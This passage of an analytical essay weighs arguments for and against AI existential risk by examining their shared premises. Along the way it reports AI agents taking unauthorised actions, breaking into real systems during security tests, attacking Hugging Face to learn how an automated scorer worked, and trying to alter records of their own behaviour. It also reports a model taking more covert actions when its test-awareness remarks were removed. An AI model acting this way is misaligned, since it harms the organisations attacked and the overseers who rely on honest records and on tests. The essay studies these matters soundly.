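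Participants in the tournament also forecast AI progress by 2025, and the Institute later checked their forecasts. Superforecasters gave about a 2% chance that an AI system would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts gave about 9%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal score in July 2025. Across four questions about AI benchmarks, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of about 10%, and experts gave them about 25%. Both groups underestimated progress, and the superforecasters, who were less worried about AI, underestimated it more. In a 2026 report on the future of AI research, the Institute said that its median expert was probably still underestimating progress substantially.

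This doesn't show that the experts are right about extinction. The Institute found that people who forecast well on the short-term questions gave much the same estimates of long-term risk as people who forecast badly. Forecasting a maths contest is also very different from forecasting a catastrophe, and someone can misjudge the speed of AI progress and still be right about how dangerous AI is. But the sceptics gave low estimates partly because they expected slow change, and that assumption misled them on the AI questions we can check.

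These results weaken Narayanan and Kapoor's case less, because it allows for sudden improvements in methods. After GPT-5 disappointed many people in 2025, some readers moved towards their view. Narayanan and Kapoor called this strange in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, and asked how reliable people's evidence could be if one product changed their minds. The same question applies after an impressive release.

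### How the wording changes the numbers

Estimates of small probabilities also depend on the format of the question. In a survey that the Forecasting Research Institute published in 2023, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered with a percentage. When they answered in the form "1 in X" and saw examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning, the median was 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times smaller. Superforecasters regularly work with small probabilities and may well be less affected, but an effect this large makes it risky to rely on the difference between 0.38% and 3%.

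Wording can also push answers the other way. In 2025 the Institute described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI in 2030 and asked a panel which would fit best. Even the slow scenario included AI that could do roughly half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours. One of the researchers fairly replied to critics that "best matching" also covers slower outcomes, but a list that starts with so much progress could still make rapid progress seem more normal.

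The panel members predicted what share of the panel would choose each scenario in 2030, rather than the probability of each scenario. Someone who is 51% sure that the share will be 30% gives the same answer as someone who is 99% sure. The Institute first reported the average answers, 28% for slow progress and 23% for rapid progress, as probabilities, and corrected this after readers objected.

### How well supported is continuity?

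An optimist may answer that the assumption of continuity with the past is so well supported that it matters little if several arguments share it. Steam engines, electricity and computers all took decades to transform the economy, and it would be odd to ignore that pattern.

However, continuity can mean that change is predictable or that it is slow enough for people to respond. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) treats continuity and rupture as rival hypotheses, finds signs of both, and proposes tests to tell them apart, including whether simple scaling models keep predicting AI performance and whether labour markets, education and law adapt within years. AI could pass the first test and fail the second, because an ability that doubles every few months is predictable but fast. The optimistic case needs change to be slow enough for people to respond, which a smooth trend doesn't guarantee.

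Conclusions drawn from history also depend on which part of it one chooses. The concerned participants in the 2023 project started from the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones, including large mammals on most continents. The optimists therefore have to explain why AI is more like electricity than like a new species. Narayanan and Kapoor do so by arguing that people can keep AI as a tool.

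The previous section's formula for a shared premise shows how much the optimistic case depends on continuity. Suppose the historical argument and the forecasts would each have a likelihood ratio of 4 if continuity holds, and would look just as good if it doesn't, whether or not a catastrophe is coming. Treating them as independent gives a combined ratio of 16. The formula gives about 9 for someone who is 95% sure of continuity and 2.3 for someone who is 60% sure. Even these figures are too high, since continuity is itself less probable in a world that is heading for a catastrophe.

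### The good behaviour of present models

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, two AI researchers, argue in *AI is easy to control* (2023) that the chance of a catastrophic AI takeover is about 1%. Their main reason is that developers have far more control over a model than anyone has over a person. Developers can read and change every number inside a model, use this access in training to push it directly towards the behaviour they want, and test it in thousands of invented situations. Belrose and Pope add that human moral judgements appear throughout the text that models learn from, so a model should pick them up early, before it is capable enough to be dangerous.

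This argument assumes that training will work as well on much more capable models as it does on present ones, and that models behave the same way when they think nobody is watching. It does not depend on how quickly electricity spread, and it would be nearly as strong if AI turned out to be unlike any earlier technology. Being able to read every number in a model also doesn't mean we understand what the numbers do.

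Work by the laboratories supports the argument but also shows its weakness. In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, trained OpenAI's o3 model not to take covert actions, such as withholding information from its users. In their tests, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the trained model remarked more often in its written reasoning that it might be in a test, and when the researchers edited those remarks out, it took more covert actions. Part of the improvement therefore probably came from the model recognising the tests.

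The claim that present models behave well also needs qualifying, because OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in 2026 that their agents had broken into other organisations' systems during security tests. Training has clearly made models more useful and mostly better behaved, but it is harder to say how much we can infer from this about more capable systems, and optimists disagree about it. Narayanan and Kapoor regard training as a brittle defence against misuse and expect the main protection against misaligned systems to come from outside the model, for example from better cybersecurity.

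### Criticism of the theoretical arguments

Many optimists mostly rebut the arguments for concern. In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), Belrose and Pope criticise the claim that a model that performs well in training is probably a schemer, meaning that it is hiding its real goals. Supporters of the claim reason that a schemer with almost any goal would behave well in training to survive it, so there are many more possible schemers than honest models. Belrose and Pope reply that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks can't cope with new data, because far more networks fit the training examples and fail on everything else than succeed on both. In practice, trained networks cope with new data quite well, so counting possibilities gives the wrong answer in a case we can check.

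Narayanan and Kapoor criticise the scenario in which an AI told to make as many paperclips as possible turns the whole world into paperclips. They argue that such a system would have to prove itself on smaller jobs long before anyone gave it real power, and that a robot that broke traffic laws or stole to fetch paperclips quickly would immediately be sent back for fixing. This criticism works against a system that follows instructions too literally. If the system understands what its testers want to see, however, the criticism depends on the same premise as Belrose and Pope's argument, that models behave the same way when nobody is watching. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that deception is an engineering problem, and that better AI also makes deception easier to detect.

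They also call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and research could settle the matter. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until further measurements resolved the uncertainty. But before those measurements, 2% was the right figure to plan with. The AI Futures Project objects to setting such risks apart and then giving them low priority. That objection seems right, since research could also show that the risk is real.

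Refuting an argument for risk doesn't provide evidence of safety. Suppose someone puts the chance of catastrophe at 5%, or odds of 1:19, before hearing an argument with a likelihood ratio of 4 in favour of catastrophe. Her odds become 4:19, or about 17%. If a critic then shows that the argument is worthless, she should return to 5% and go no lower. On an argument map, the criticism is an objection to one of the arrows supporting the case for concern, and it adds no arrow supporting the optimistic case.

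If the danger were real, we might expect years of work by clever people to have produced at least one sound argument for it, so repeated failure to do so would be mild evidence of safety. But few of the critics claim to have refuted every argument.

### Limits on what AI can do

Narayanan and Kapoor think that most talk of superintelligence is confused, because people become powerful through their tools and AI is one of those tools. They therefore compare AI with people who use AI, and expect it to far outperform them in few areas. Machines beat people at chess because chess rewards fast calculation, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that trained people are already close to the limit in forecasting elections and in persuading others to act against their own interests. They predict that AI won't do meaningfully better at either. They also argue that much useful knowledge comes from slow experiments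 on people and organisations, and that societies won't let AI developers speed these up very much.

New evidence weakens the case for the prediction about persuasion. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI systems beat champion debaters and were nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. These results don't strictly contradict the prediction, since Narayanan and Kapoor had already noted that people often give to charity voluntarily. But the claim that trained people are near the limit of persuasion in general now looks doubtful.

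Other claims about limits go out of date in the same way. One podcast guest in the study by Koçak and colleagues argued that AI gives no meaningful help with biological weapons. In its 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic said that Mythos 5 without its safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, though it judged that the model hadn't reached its threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. Arguments from physical limits last longer. For example, Richards and his co-authors argue that a superintelligence would still need people for energy and computer chips.

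A limit on AI's abilities supports the optimistic case only if it takes effect before AI becomes dangerous. For example, even if AI never became more persuasive than a skilled human, it might still do enormous harm by holding millions of conversations at once.

### Many AI systems checking one another

The last argument is that no single AI could take over because others would stop it. LeCun makes a version of it in the study by Koçak and colleagues. He expects everyone to have a personal AI assistant that works like a spam filter and is at least as capable as any AI trying to manipulate them. He also expects breakthroughs to spread quickly through the industry, so nobody gains a lasting lead, and he says new technologies have always produced countermeasures.

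The argument that countermeasures and AI assistants will protect people depends on other premises in the optimistic case. It assumes that countermeasures will work as they have in the past, that training has made the assistants loyal, and that no system gets far ahead of the rest. Gradual progress would make the last of these more likely.

The arguments from defensive AI and slow adoption may each be reassuring alone, but if one is true, the other is weaker. If organisations adopt AI slowly, they will adopt AI defences slowly too, while attackers need not wait for anyone. Narayanan and Kapoor name schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies as places that lack good defences today.

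### What optimists say on podcasts

Koçak and colleagues also grouped the optimistic arguments about existential risk into 38 causal mechanisms, each a sequence of steps that one or more speakers relied on. On how quickly AI could become decisively powerful, they found 8 optimistic mechanisms in 21 chains of reasoning. On whether people can engineer AI's motives and keep control of it, they found 12 in 29 chains. Sorted by the claim they mainly depend on, these 20 mechanisms look like this:

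| Main claim | Chains |
|---|---|
| AI would have no harmful aims (it lacks evolved drives, or would be too wise or too indifferent to hurt us) | 15 |
| Progress will stay gradual | 12 |
| People will keep control | 8 |
| Physical or practical limits will prevent a catastrophe | 6 |
| Rival AI systems will check one another | 4 |
| The arguments for doom are confused | 4 |
| Alignment can succeed | 1 |

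These numbers measure how often guests gave each reason, not how good the reasons are. The most common mechanism, that there is no credible near-term path to superintelligence, appears in ten chains from ten speakers, but those speakers may have been relying on the same few facts, and some may have spoken years before the present models existed. Belrose and Pope's main argument, that training works, is in the bottom row. The counts also depend on how finely the language models divided the material. On the same two questions, the pessimists have fewer mechanisms (13) but more chains (70).

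The top row belongs mostly with the criticism of theoretical arguments. Guests say, for example, that AI has no instinct for survival because it didn't evolve. They are replying to the claim that a system with almost any goal would avoid being switched off, but that claim doesn't rely on instinct, since a system that is off can't achieve its goal. No observation supports the prediction that a superintelligence would be wise or indifferent, because nobody has built one.

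### Removing the premises

The table sets out the six lines in the form used for the premise-removal test.

| Line | Observations | Main premises | What remains if they fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow spread | Electrification, computers, early figures on AI adoption | Continuity with past technologies; danger comes mainly from widespread use | A good description of the economy so far |
| Low forecasts | Estimates by superforecasters and some experts | Continuity; short-range skill extends to a whole century | Doubts about AI's goals and about how easy it is to kill everyone |
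| Present models | Behaviour in use and in tests; results of training | Training will work on later models; models behave the same unobserved | Evidence about present models in familiar situations |
| Criticism | None of its own | The criticism is sound | Nothing |
| Limits | Physical needs; speed of experiments; human skill at persuasion | Limits take effect before AI becomes dangerous | Reasons to expect delay |
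| Rival systems | Past countermeasures | Continuity; training will work on later models; no system gets far ahead | Very little |

Several of the arguments for optimism do depend on continuity, but not all of them. Slow spread and the low forecasts form one group, the behaviour of present models a second, and the limits a third. The argument from rival systems depends on the premises of the first two groups, so it isn't a separate group. Criticism of the case for concern weakens that case, so it doesn't count here either. That leaves three groups, where optimists might have claimed six.

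| Premise removed | Lines that lose most of their weight | Groups left |
|---|---|---|
| Continuity with past technologies | Slow spread, low forecasts, rival systems | 2 |
| Danger comes mainly from widespread use | Slow spread | 3, one of them weaker |
| Training will work on later models | Present models, rival systems | 2 |
| Models behave the same unobserved | Present models, rival systems | 2 |
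| Limits take effect before AI becomes dangerous | Limits | 2 |
| Continuity and the success of training together | Slow spread, low forecasts, present models, rival systems | 1 |

The last row matters because one event could make both premises false. If AI abilities rose very quickly, institutions would have little time to adapt, and developers would be relying on training methods they had tested only on much weaker systems. The optimistic case would then rest only on the limits, and the rapid rise would be a reason to doubt those as well.

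## What the case for concern rests on

Split by the same rule as the optimistic case, the case for concern has seven lines of evidence:

- AI systems may have goals that diverge from human ones, and power would help them achieve almost any goal.
- Systems far more intelligent than people may dominate them, as people dominate other animals.
- Present models sometimes misbehave.
- Many experts think the risk is serious.
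- Competition pushes companies and governments to weaken safeguards.
- People may misuse AI, for instance to make weapons or seize power.
- People may hand so many decisions to AI that they gradually lose their influence over the future.

These arguments support the broad claim that AI may cause an existential catastrophe by some route. Carlsmith's six premises cover only power-seeking systems, so they leave out misuse. The routes are also separate, since evidence that terrorists could build a weapon with AI doesn't make an AI takeover more probable. An optimist has to consider every route improbable, because a single probable one is enough to justify concern.

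### Ten arguments, sorted by premise

*Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* (Grace and Young, 2024), a list published by the research group AI Impacts, is useful for practising the test. Grace and Young reduce each argument to a few premises and add some counterarguments. They warn that the arguments often don't use independent evidence, and that some describe the same path to the same catastrophe in different terms. A reader on the forum LessWrong objected to rating each argument by a factor such as 2 or 10, because the likelihood ratios aren't conditionally independent.

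For two of the most disputed premises, the table shows which arguments need each one. An argument needs a premise if the argument mostly fails without it, whether or not Grace and Young state the premise.

| Argument | Main claim | Needs AI far more capable than people? | Needs AI with goals of its own? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent non-aligned agents | AI systems will be able to achieve goals that conflict with human welfare | Yes | Yes |
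| Second species | AI will dominate people as people dominate other animals | Yes | Yes, unstated |
| Loss of control via inferiority | People will leave most decisions to AI systems that decide better | Yes, at making decisions | No |
| Loss of control via speed | AI will make events move too fast for people to steer | No | No |
| Human non-alignment | AI will help some people create a future that others find catastrophic | No | No |
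| Catastrophic tools | AI will speed up other dangerous technologies and spread access to them | No | No |
| Powerful black boxes | Nobody understands how AI systems work, so powerful ones may do vast unintended harm | No | No |
| Multi-agent dynamics | AI will intensify competition that harms everyone | No | No |
| Large impacts | AI will have very large effects, which usually bring large risks | No | No |
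| Expert opinion | Median estimates in informed groups are often between 0.4% and 5% | Depends on the experts' reasons | Depends on the experts' reasons |

Three arguments depend on AI being far more capable than people, and two of those also depend on it having goals of its own. Six depend on neither. Some entries are debatable, such as the argument from speed, which would be much stronger with AI that capable because ordinary AI may not speed things up very much.

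A critic who shows that AI systems won't have goals of their own has therefore answered only two of the ten arguments, though Grace and Young name the most supporters for those two. The six that need neither premise are weaker than their number suggests. The argument from large impacts shows only that some risks will probably rise, and as Grace and Young point out, the world's electricity supply also has very large effects, though no one calls it an existential risk. The argument from human non-alignment applies to anything that gives people more power. The arguments from speed and from catastrophic tools both rely on AI greatly speeding up technological progress.

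Counterarguments can overlap too. One reply to both the argument from competent non-aligned agents and the argument from loss of control via inferiority is that people already live alongside corporations, which are more competent than any individual. A critic who uses this reply against both arguments has made only one objection, and it is debatable because a corporation still consists of people.

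### The pessimists' arguments on podcasts

Koçak and colleagues found 32 pessimistic mechanisms for existential risk, compared with 38 optimistic ones. Twenty of the 32 concern three questions: the pace of AI progress (5 mechanisms in 35 chains of reasoning), whether people can control AI (8 in 35) and misuse (7 in 16). Sorted by the claim they mainly depend on, they look like this:

| Main claim | Mechanisms | Chains |
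|---|---|---|
| AI will act on harmful goals of its own | 4 | 29 |
| Safety work and oversight won't keep up | 5 | 27 |
| People won't understand or match a superior intelligence | 3 | 13 |
| People will misuse AI | 4 | 12 |
| People will gradually lose their role | 3 | 4 |
| AI can do more damage as life moves online | 1 | 1 |

The first two rows contain about two-thirds of the chains, and they are mostly two halves of one argument. Harmful goals lead to catastrophe only if oversight fails, and weak oversight matters only if there is something dangerous to oversee. An argument map would usually show the two claims as joint premises sharing one arrow.

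There is also repetition within the rows. The mechanisms about runaway technology, rapid progress and unsafe scaling have 24 chains in total, and all three include the step that safety lags behind ability. The most common mechanism, with 14 chains from 12 speakers, is that a superintelligence with misaligned goals would seek resources, protect itself and have no place for people in its plans. This repeats the first line of the case for concern almost word for word.

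Misuse is unusual among the arguments for concern because many optimists agree that it is a danger. Eight speakers whose conclusions the models classified as optimistic argued that the real danger is people misusing AI rather than AI acting on its own. Their argument is reassuring about an AI takeover, but it also supports the case for concern about misuse.

Pessimistic conclusions also had slightly more premises than optimistic ones, an average of 5.85 compared with 5.47 across all the AI topics in the study. Koçak and colleagues suggest that pessimists on this podcast may have felt they had to argue at greater length. The difference is small, but giving each stated premise its own probability would make the pessimists look a little less convincing just because they had explained more.

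### What each line needs

The argument from goals depends on three premises, which are that AI systems will be far more capable than people, that they will have long-range goals of their own, and that many of them will be willing to disempower humanity. Thorstad thinks the argument's supporters haven't established the third. The argument from superior intelligence depends on the first two, and the only observation supporting it is that humans dominate other animals. Grace and Young's counterarguments are that humans may owe their position more to shared culture than to individual intelligence, that elephants are much cleverer than beetles but don't dominate them, and that powerful countries control weaker ones without wiping them out.

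Competition isn't an existential threat by itself, but it makes other dangers worse by giving people less time and less reason to be careful. Public statements from 2026 differ. TechRadar's *Google’s Gemini hacked three companies during Irregular AI ‘capture-the-flag’ testing* quotes President Trump saying that "whoever wins AI, wins!", while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued for slowing down. We would expect both statements if competitive pressure is strong, since a company that felt no pressure could slow down without asking others to join it.

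The argument from misuse assumes that AI will help attackers more than defenders, and that the resulting harm will be permanent and severe. Grace and Young note that people don't necessarily use every terrible technology they develop, and that technologies capable of causing extinction may not be feasible soon. But in the most common misuse mechanism among the podcast pessimists, which appears in seven chains, a government or company uses AI to watch and control a whole population, perhaps forever. This requires no new weapon, and it could count as an existential catastrophe under the wide definition.

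People could gradually lose influence even if AI systems don't want anything, by handing over decisions to systems that decide better and eventually being unable to take those decisions back. One objection is that people already use software far better than they are at many tasks without losing power to it, and another is that users can compare AI systems and abandon the untrustworthy ones. The final step, that a future outside human control would be bad, is also doubtful. If the systems reliably did what people wanted, the result might be quite good, so the argument depends on at least mild misalignment.

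### Experts who share a background

For eight of the ten arguments, Grace and Young list people who have spoken favourably about the argument. The lists have 20 entries but only 13 different people. Joe Carlsmith and Richard Ngo appear three times each, and Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Nick Bostrom twice each, so five people account for 12 of the 20 entries. Katja Grace herself is one of the 13.

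The organisers of the 2023 adversarial collaboration found many of the concerned participants through Open Philanthropy, where Carlsmith wrote his report, so the participants' circle overlapped with his. People who read and discuss the same reports tend to make the same mistakes. People who find the arguments convincing are also more likely to take jobs in AI safety, so a survey of AI safety researchers would find plenty of concern even if the arguments were poor. Likewise, a survey of AI company founders would probably find plenty of optimism.

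The sceptics in the collaboration need a similar discount, since most were superforecasters from one earlier tournament.

Supporters of the case for concern can reply that an idea's origin doesn't matter if other people can check it. If a small group of friends claims that a drug works, a good trial by strangers will settle the question. This reply works for claims such as "AI agents will hide what they are doing to pass a test", which anyone with access to the agents can investigate. It doesn't help with an estimate that the risk of catastrophe this century is 20%, which nobody can check in time. Grace and Young also say they know of no expert group with a proven record of forecasting speculative events more than five years ahead.

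A prediction made before the observation is also a real test, but it is a strong test only if the other side expected something different.

### Counting the incidents of 2026

In 2026 several organisations reported that AI agents had acted against real people or organisations without authorisation during security tests. Anyone using these reports as evidence first has to work out how many separate things went wrong.

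Irregular, a security testing firm, ran the tests behind the announcements from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces the announcements made before Google's to a single test scenario, in which the models had internet access by mistake and the invented name of their target matched a real web address. Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, reports that Irregular included Google's case in the same issue and had told the companies in late July. The companies then made their announcements separately. Someone who followed the news would have heard about four companies losing control of four models, when much of the trouble came from one badly configured test.

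The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* quotes the computer scientist Alan Woodward's objection that "a shared root cause is not the same thing as a single incident." Anthropic had described three incidents, and Irregular's account examined only one. Woodward is right if the aim is to count the damage, since each victim was harmed separately. But the incidents are separate pieces of evidence about AI only to the extent that they could have happened without the shared mistake.

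The four cases provide some extra information. Models from four developers entered systems they should have left alone, so an odd feature of one company's training can't be the whole explanation. But the cases don't show whether models would do this outside a faulty test. In a statement quoted by TechRadar, Google said its model thought the websites were part of the exercise and stopped in all three cases.

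The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a separate incident in July, when it ran one security challenge 122 times with several models. In ten runs, an agent took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI (2026) explains that AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access but had not told them exactly how they could use it. One of the OpenAI model's actions also relied on a credential that another company's agent had left in public, so the 19 actions aren't all independent of one another. The programmer Simon Willison found the behaviour "entirely unsurprising" given the internet access and the disabled safeguards.

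The third case began in OpenAI's own tests. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate were communicating on a shared message board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Many of the agents had impossible tasks because of a mistake in the test. METR concluded that the attack seemed mainly intended to learn how the automated scorer worked, and that agents joined it even though they recognised it was outside their assigned tasks. Agents also looked for ways to alter the records of their own behaviour.

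This is much better evidence of dangerous behaviour than a model mistaking a real website for a practice one. But the 700 agents ran on only a few models and divided the work among themselves. Nine of 30 agents that METR sampled at random had assignments that led back to a single coordinating agent. If the agents' behaviour had a correlation of 0.5, all 700 would provide about as much evidence as two independent observations.

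### Who checked the reports

METR sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to work at OpenAI for six days. The investigators took no payment but used roughly $400,000 of free computing credits. OpenAI supplied the transcripts, set the dates the investigation covered, and could remove non-public information from the report. The investigators had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. They also admit that some of their drafting decisions were affected by not wanting to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, though they stand by their conclusions. A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, the LessWrong copy of the report, blamed OpenAI for demanding such restrictive terms.

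These terms would be a bigger problem if the report had been reassuring. OpenAI's influence would probably have made the findings milder, and they were still very damaging. The report could also be biased in the other direction, since one of its three investigators, Ajeya Cotra, appears twice on AI Impacts' lists. Shared origins would matter little if others could check the conclusions against the transcripts, but most of the transcripts remain private.

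Redwood Research's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is METR's report posted on another website. OpenAI's report on the attack drew partly on METR's work. The three publications therefore count as fewer than two independent accounts.

AISI is independent of the companies whose models it tests, so it had no commercial reason to hide their failures. But it was investigating its own test and may have missed its own mistakes. The Record reports that AISI committed to an independent review. Irregular also investigated itself, and Woodward complained that outsiders could not check anything in its account.

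| Where it went wrong | Who published reports | What made it possible | Who examined it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular's tests | Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, Google, Irregular | Internet access left on by mistake | Irregular and its customers |
| AISI's test | AISI, OpenAI | Deliberate internet access with unclear limits | AISI |
| OpenAI's tests | OpenAI, METR, Redwood Research | Agents found a way to communicate | OpenAI; METR with Redwood Research |

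The table contains ten reports but only three failures. The failures are not fully independent, because all three happened in hacking tests, where the models' task was to break into something. That may have made the models much more likely to attack other systems than they would be in ordinary use.

In the earlier invented example, each failure has a likelihood ratio of 4 if tests predict real use, and there is a 60% chance that they do. Three failures then have a combined ratio of 2.44, and counting all ten reports as failures would raise it only to 2.50. Ignoring the shared premise and multiplying ten ratios of 4 would give more than a million.

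The three failures might also have a common cause inside the models. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators to ask whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour. If companies train their models in similar ways, and this training teaches the models to pass tests by any available means, the failures are connected. That connection doesn't weaken the evidence, because the effect of training is what we want to learn about, whereas a shared flaw in how the tests were configured would weaken it.

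### Did anyone predict this?

People worried about AI argued long before 2026 that a capable system would gather resources and avoid correction to reach its goal. Grace and Young cite Bostrom's 2014 book for the argument about competent agents with bad goals, and none of their ten arguments relies on observed misbehaviour. The incidents are therefore new evidence that nobody designed those arguments to fit.

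Predicting incidents like these was only a moderately difficult test for the case for concern. Willison was not surprised by the AISI incident, and Narayanan and Kapoor, who regard deception as an engineering problem, could also have expected agents to cheat on badly designed tests. Suppose such incidents had an 80% chance of happening by 2026 if AI poses a serious long-term danger, and a 50% chance if it doesn't. The likelihood ratio is then 1.6, which raises an undecided person's probability of serious danger from 50% to about 62%.

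Cotra, who had taken the danger seriously for years, called the attack a major warning shot in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. If even she was surprised, the prediction was probably less precise than it looks in hindsight. An event that surprises both sides can still be evidence for the side it surprised less.

The incidents also support only part of the theory. The agents at OpenAI sought access and tried to alter records to pass a test that would soon be over. This suggests that power is useful even for small goals, but it doesn't show that AI systems will have the long-range goals a takeover would probably require.

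### Seven lines in three groups

The table below uses the same form as the one for the optimistic case.

| Line | Observations | Main premises | What remains if they fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diverging goals | None of its own | AI will be far more capable than people; it will have long-range goals of its own | Accidents caused by badly specified tasks |
| Superior intelligence | Human dominance over other animals | AI will be far more capable than people; it will have long-range goals of its own | Very little |
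| Observed misbehaviour | Three failures in 2026 tests | Misbehaviour in tests predicts misbehaviour by later models in real use | Evidence about present models in hacking tests |
| Expert opinion | Public statements and surveys | The arguments that persuaded the experts; skill at long-range forecasting | Private evidence, if they have any |
| Competition | Behaviour of companies and governments | Some other danger exists | Nothing that threatens humanity's future |
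| Misuse | Help that models give attackers | AI helps attackers more than defenders; the harm can be permanent | Serious but limited harm |
| Gradual loss of influence | Few so far | AI will be far more capable than people; people can't take decisions back | A weaker version in which AI is merely cheaper |

The arguments from diverging goals, superior intelligence and gradual loss of influence form one group because all three need AI that is far more capable than people. Observed misbehaviour is a second group, and misuse is a third. Expert opinion mostly repeats the other arguments, and competition only makes the other risks worse, so neither is a separate group. A reader who is convinced by the version of gradual loss based on cheaper AI could count it as a fourth group.

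| Premise removed | Lines that lose most of their weight | Groups left |
|---|---|---|
| AI will be far more capable than people | Diverging goals, superior intelligence, gradual loss | 2, one of them weaker |
| AI will have long-range goals of its own | Diverging goals, superior intelligence | 3, one of them weaker |
| Misbehaviour in tests predicts later misbehaviour | Observed misbehaviour | 2 |
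| AI helps attackers more than defenders | Misuse | 2 |
| People won't notice and correct dangerous failures in time | Diverging goals, superior intelligence, observed misbehaviour, competition, gradual loss | 1 |
| Far superior AI and the predictive value of tests together | Diverging goals, superior intelligence, observed misbehaviour, gradual loss | 1 |

Expert opinion also counts for somewhat less in most rows. Observed misbehaviour is the weaker group of evidence in the first row, because systems no more capable than people would be much less able to cause a catastrophe.

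The case for concern loses the most when we remove the premise that correction will fail. The Checkpoints argument needs the opposite premise, that correction will work. Slow spread, in the optimistic table, depends on the same question, since extra time helps only if people use it. The misuse argument does not depend on this premise, because correcting a faulty system does not stop a person from using a working one to do harm.

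A stall in AI progress near its present level could by itself bring about the situation in the last row. There would be no far superior systems, and the misbehaviour of 2026 would be little evidence about a catastrophe. Misuse would be the only group left, and it would also be weaker, because Anthropic has judged that even its Mythos 5 model falls short of the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons.

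## Weighing the two cases against each other

After we discount for overlap, each case has about three groups of arguments, but that doesn't make the cases equally strong. Three independent groups with a likelihood ratio of 1.5 each have a combined ratio of about 3.4, so a single opposing group with a ratio of 10 would outweigh them. To compare the cases, we still have to estimate each group's ratio.

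An optimist is right only if every path to catastrophe is closed, or nearly so, because even one open path is enough for a worried person to be right.

### Paths and safeguards

Suppose AI could cause a catastrophe by four paths, such as a takeover, an engineered pandemic, a permanent dictatorship and a gradual loss of human influence, and each has a 5% chance. If the paths are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is

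1 − 0.95⁴ ≈ 18.5%

If all four must succeed or fail together, for instance because one breakthrough would open all of them and nothing else would open any, the total is only 5%.

Suppose a single danger has to get past three safeguards, such as safety training, monitoring and a shutdown procedure, and each fails 20% of the time. If the failures are independent, all three safeguards fail together 0.8% of the time (0.2³). If the failures all have the same cause, such as a system that can deceive its overseers, the safeguards fail together 20% of the time.

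Overlap among the paths therefore lowers the total risk, while overlap among the safeguards raises it. A worried person who treats overlapping paths as separate will overestimate the risk, and an optimist who treats overlapping safeguards as separate will underestimate it.

Even slight dependence among safeguards can make it much more likely that they all fail together. Suppose each of the three safeguards fails 20% of the time overall, including 5% of the time when something defeats all three at once. If their failures are otherwise independent, all three fail together 5.4% of the time, almost seven times the 0.8% expected if they were fully independent.

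Most real arguments involve both paths and safeguards. The table assumes that four dangers are certain to arise and that each has to get past three safeguards that fail 20% of the time.

| | Safeguards on a path fail independently | Safeguards on a path fail together |
|---|---|---|
| Each path has its own safeguards | 3.2% | 59% |
| The same three safeguards cover every path | 0.8% | 20% |

The safeguards are equally reliable in all four boxes, yet the risk ranges from under 1% to 59%. Two people who agree on how reliable each individual safeguard is could easily reach risk estimates this far apart.

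Different paths to catastrophe can also reinforce one another. Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) contrasts an overt AI takeover with a slow build-up of smaller harms, such as severe vulnerabilities and the erosion of economic and political structures, which weaken society until some event makes it collapse. Suppose there are four such harms, each with a 30% chance of occurring, and any three together would cause a catastrophe. Someone who assesses each harm separately will conclude that none can cause a catastrophe. But the chance that at least three occur is 8.4% if they are independent, and 30% if one cause produces all four.

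### Which paths the optimistic arguments close

An optimist's arguments have to cover all the paths. The table shows how the three groups in the optimistic case bear on three of those paths.

| Path | Slow change | Training that keeps working | Limits on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | Gives people time to correct failures | Gives systems harmless goals | Keep systems too weak to take over |
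| Misuse | Little help, since attackers needn't wait for others to adopt AI | Some help if systems refuse, but attackers may get round this | Help if AI adds little to what attackers can already do |
| Gradual loss of influence | Delays it | Helps if systems reliably do what people want | Help if AI never becomes the better decision-maker |

All three groups are relevant to a takeover, but they offer much less protection against misuse. In that case, the optimist relies mostly on limits to what AI can do, which new abilities have already weakened, and on the view that AI will help defenders at least as much as attackers.

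Suppose a reader puts the risk at 1% for a takeover, 1% for gradual loss of control and 8% for misuse. If she treats them as independent, the total is 9.8%. If a new argument led her to halve her estimate for takeover, the total would fall only to 9.4%, while halving her estimate for misuse would lower it to 5.9%. Since most of the debate is about takeover, an optimist could win many of the arguments and hardly change her total.

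The worried person still has to show that at least one path to disaster is really open. That takes more than a plausible-sounding argument, and most paths have several steps that could fail.

### Four survival stories

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026) ask optimists to say how humanity will survive. *AI Survival Stories* starts from an argument with two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. Humanity survives if either premise is false, and the paper describes two ways each could be false.

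| Story | How humanity survives | Main obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | Scientific barriers keep AI from becoming extremely powerful | AI may speed up AI research; millions of systems at the human level might be dangerous enough |
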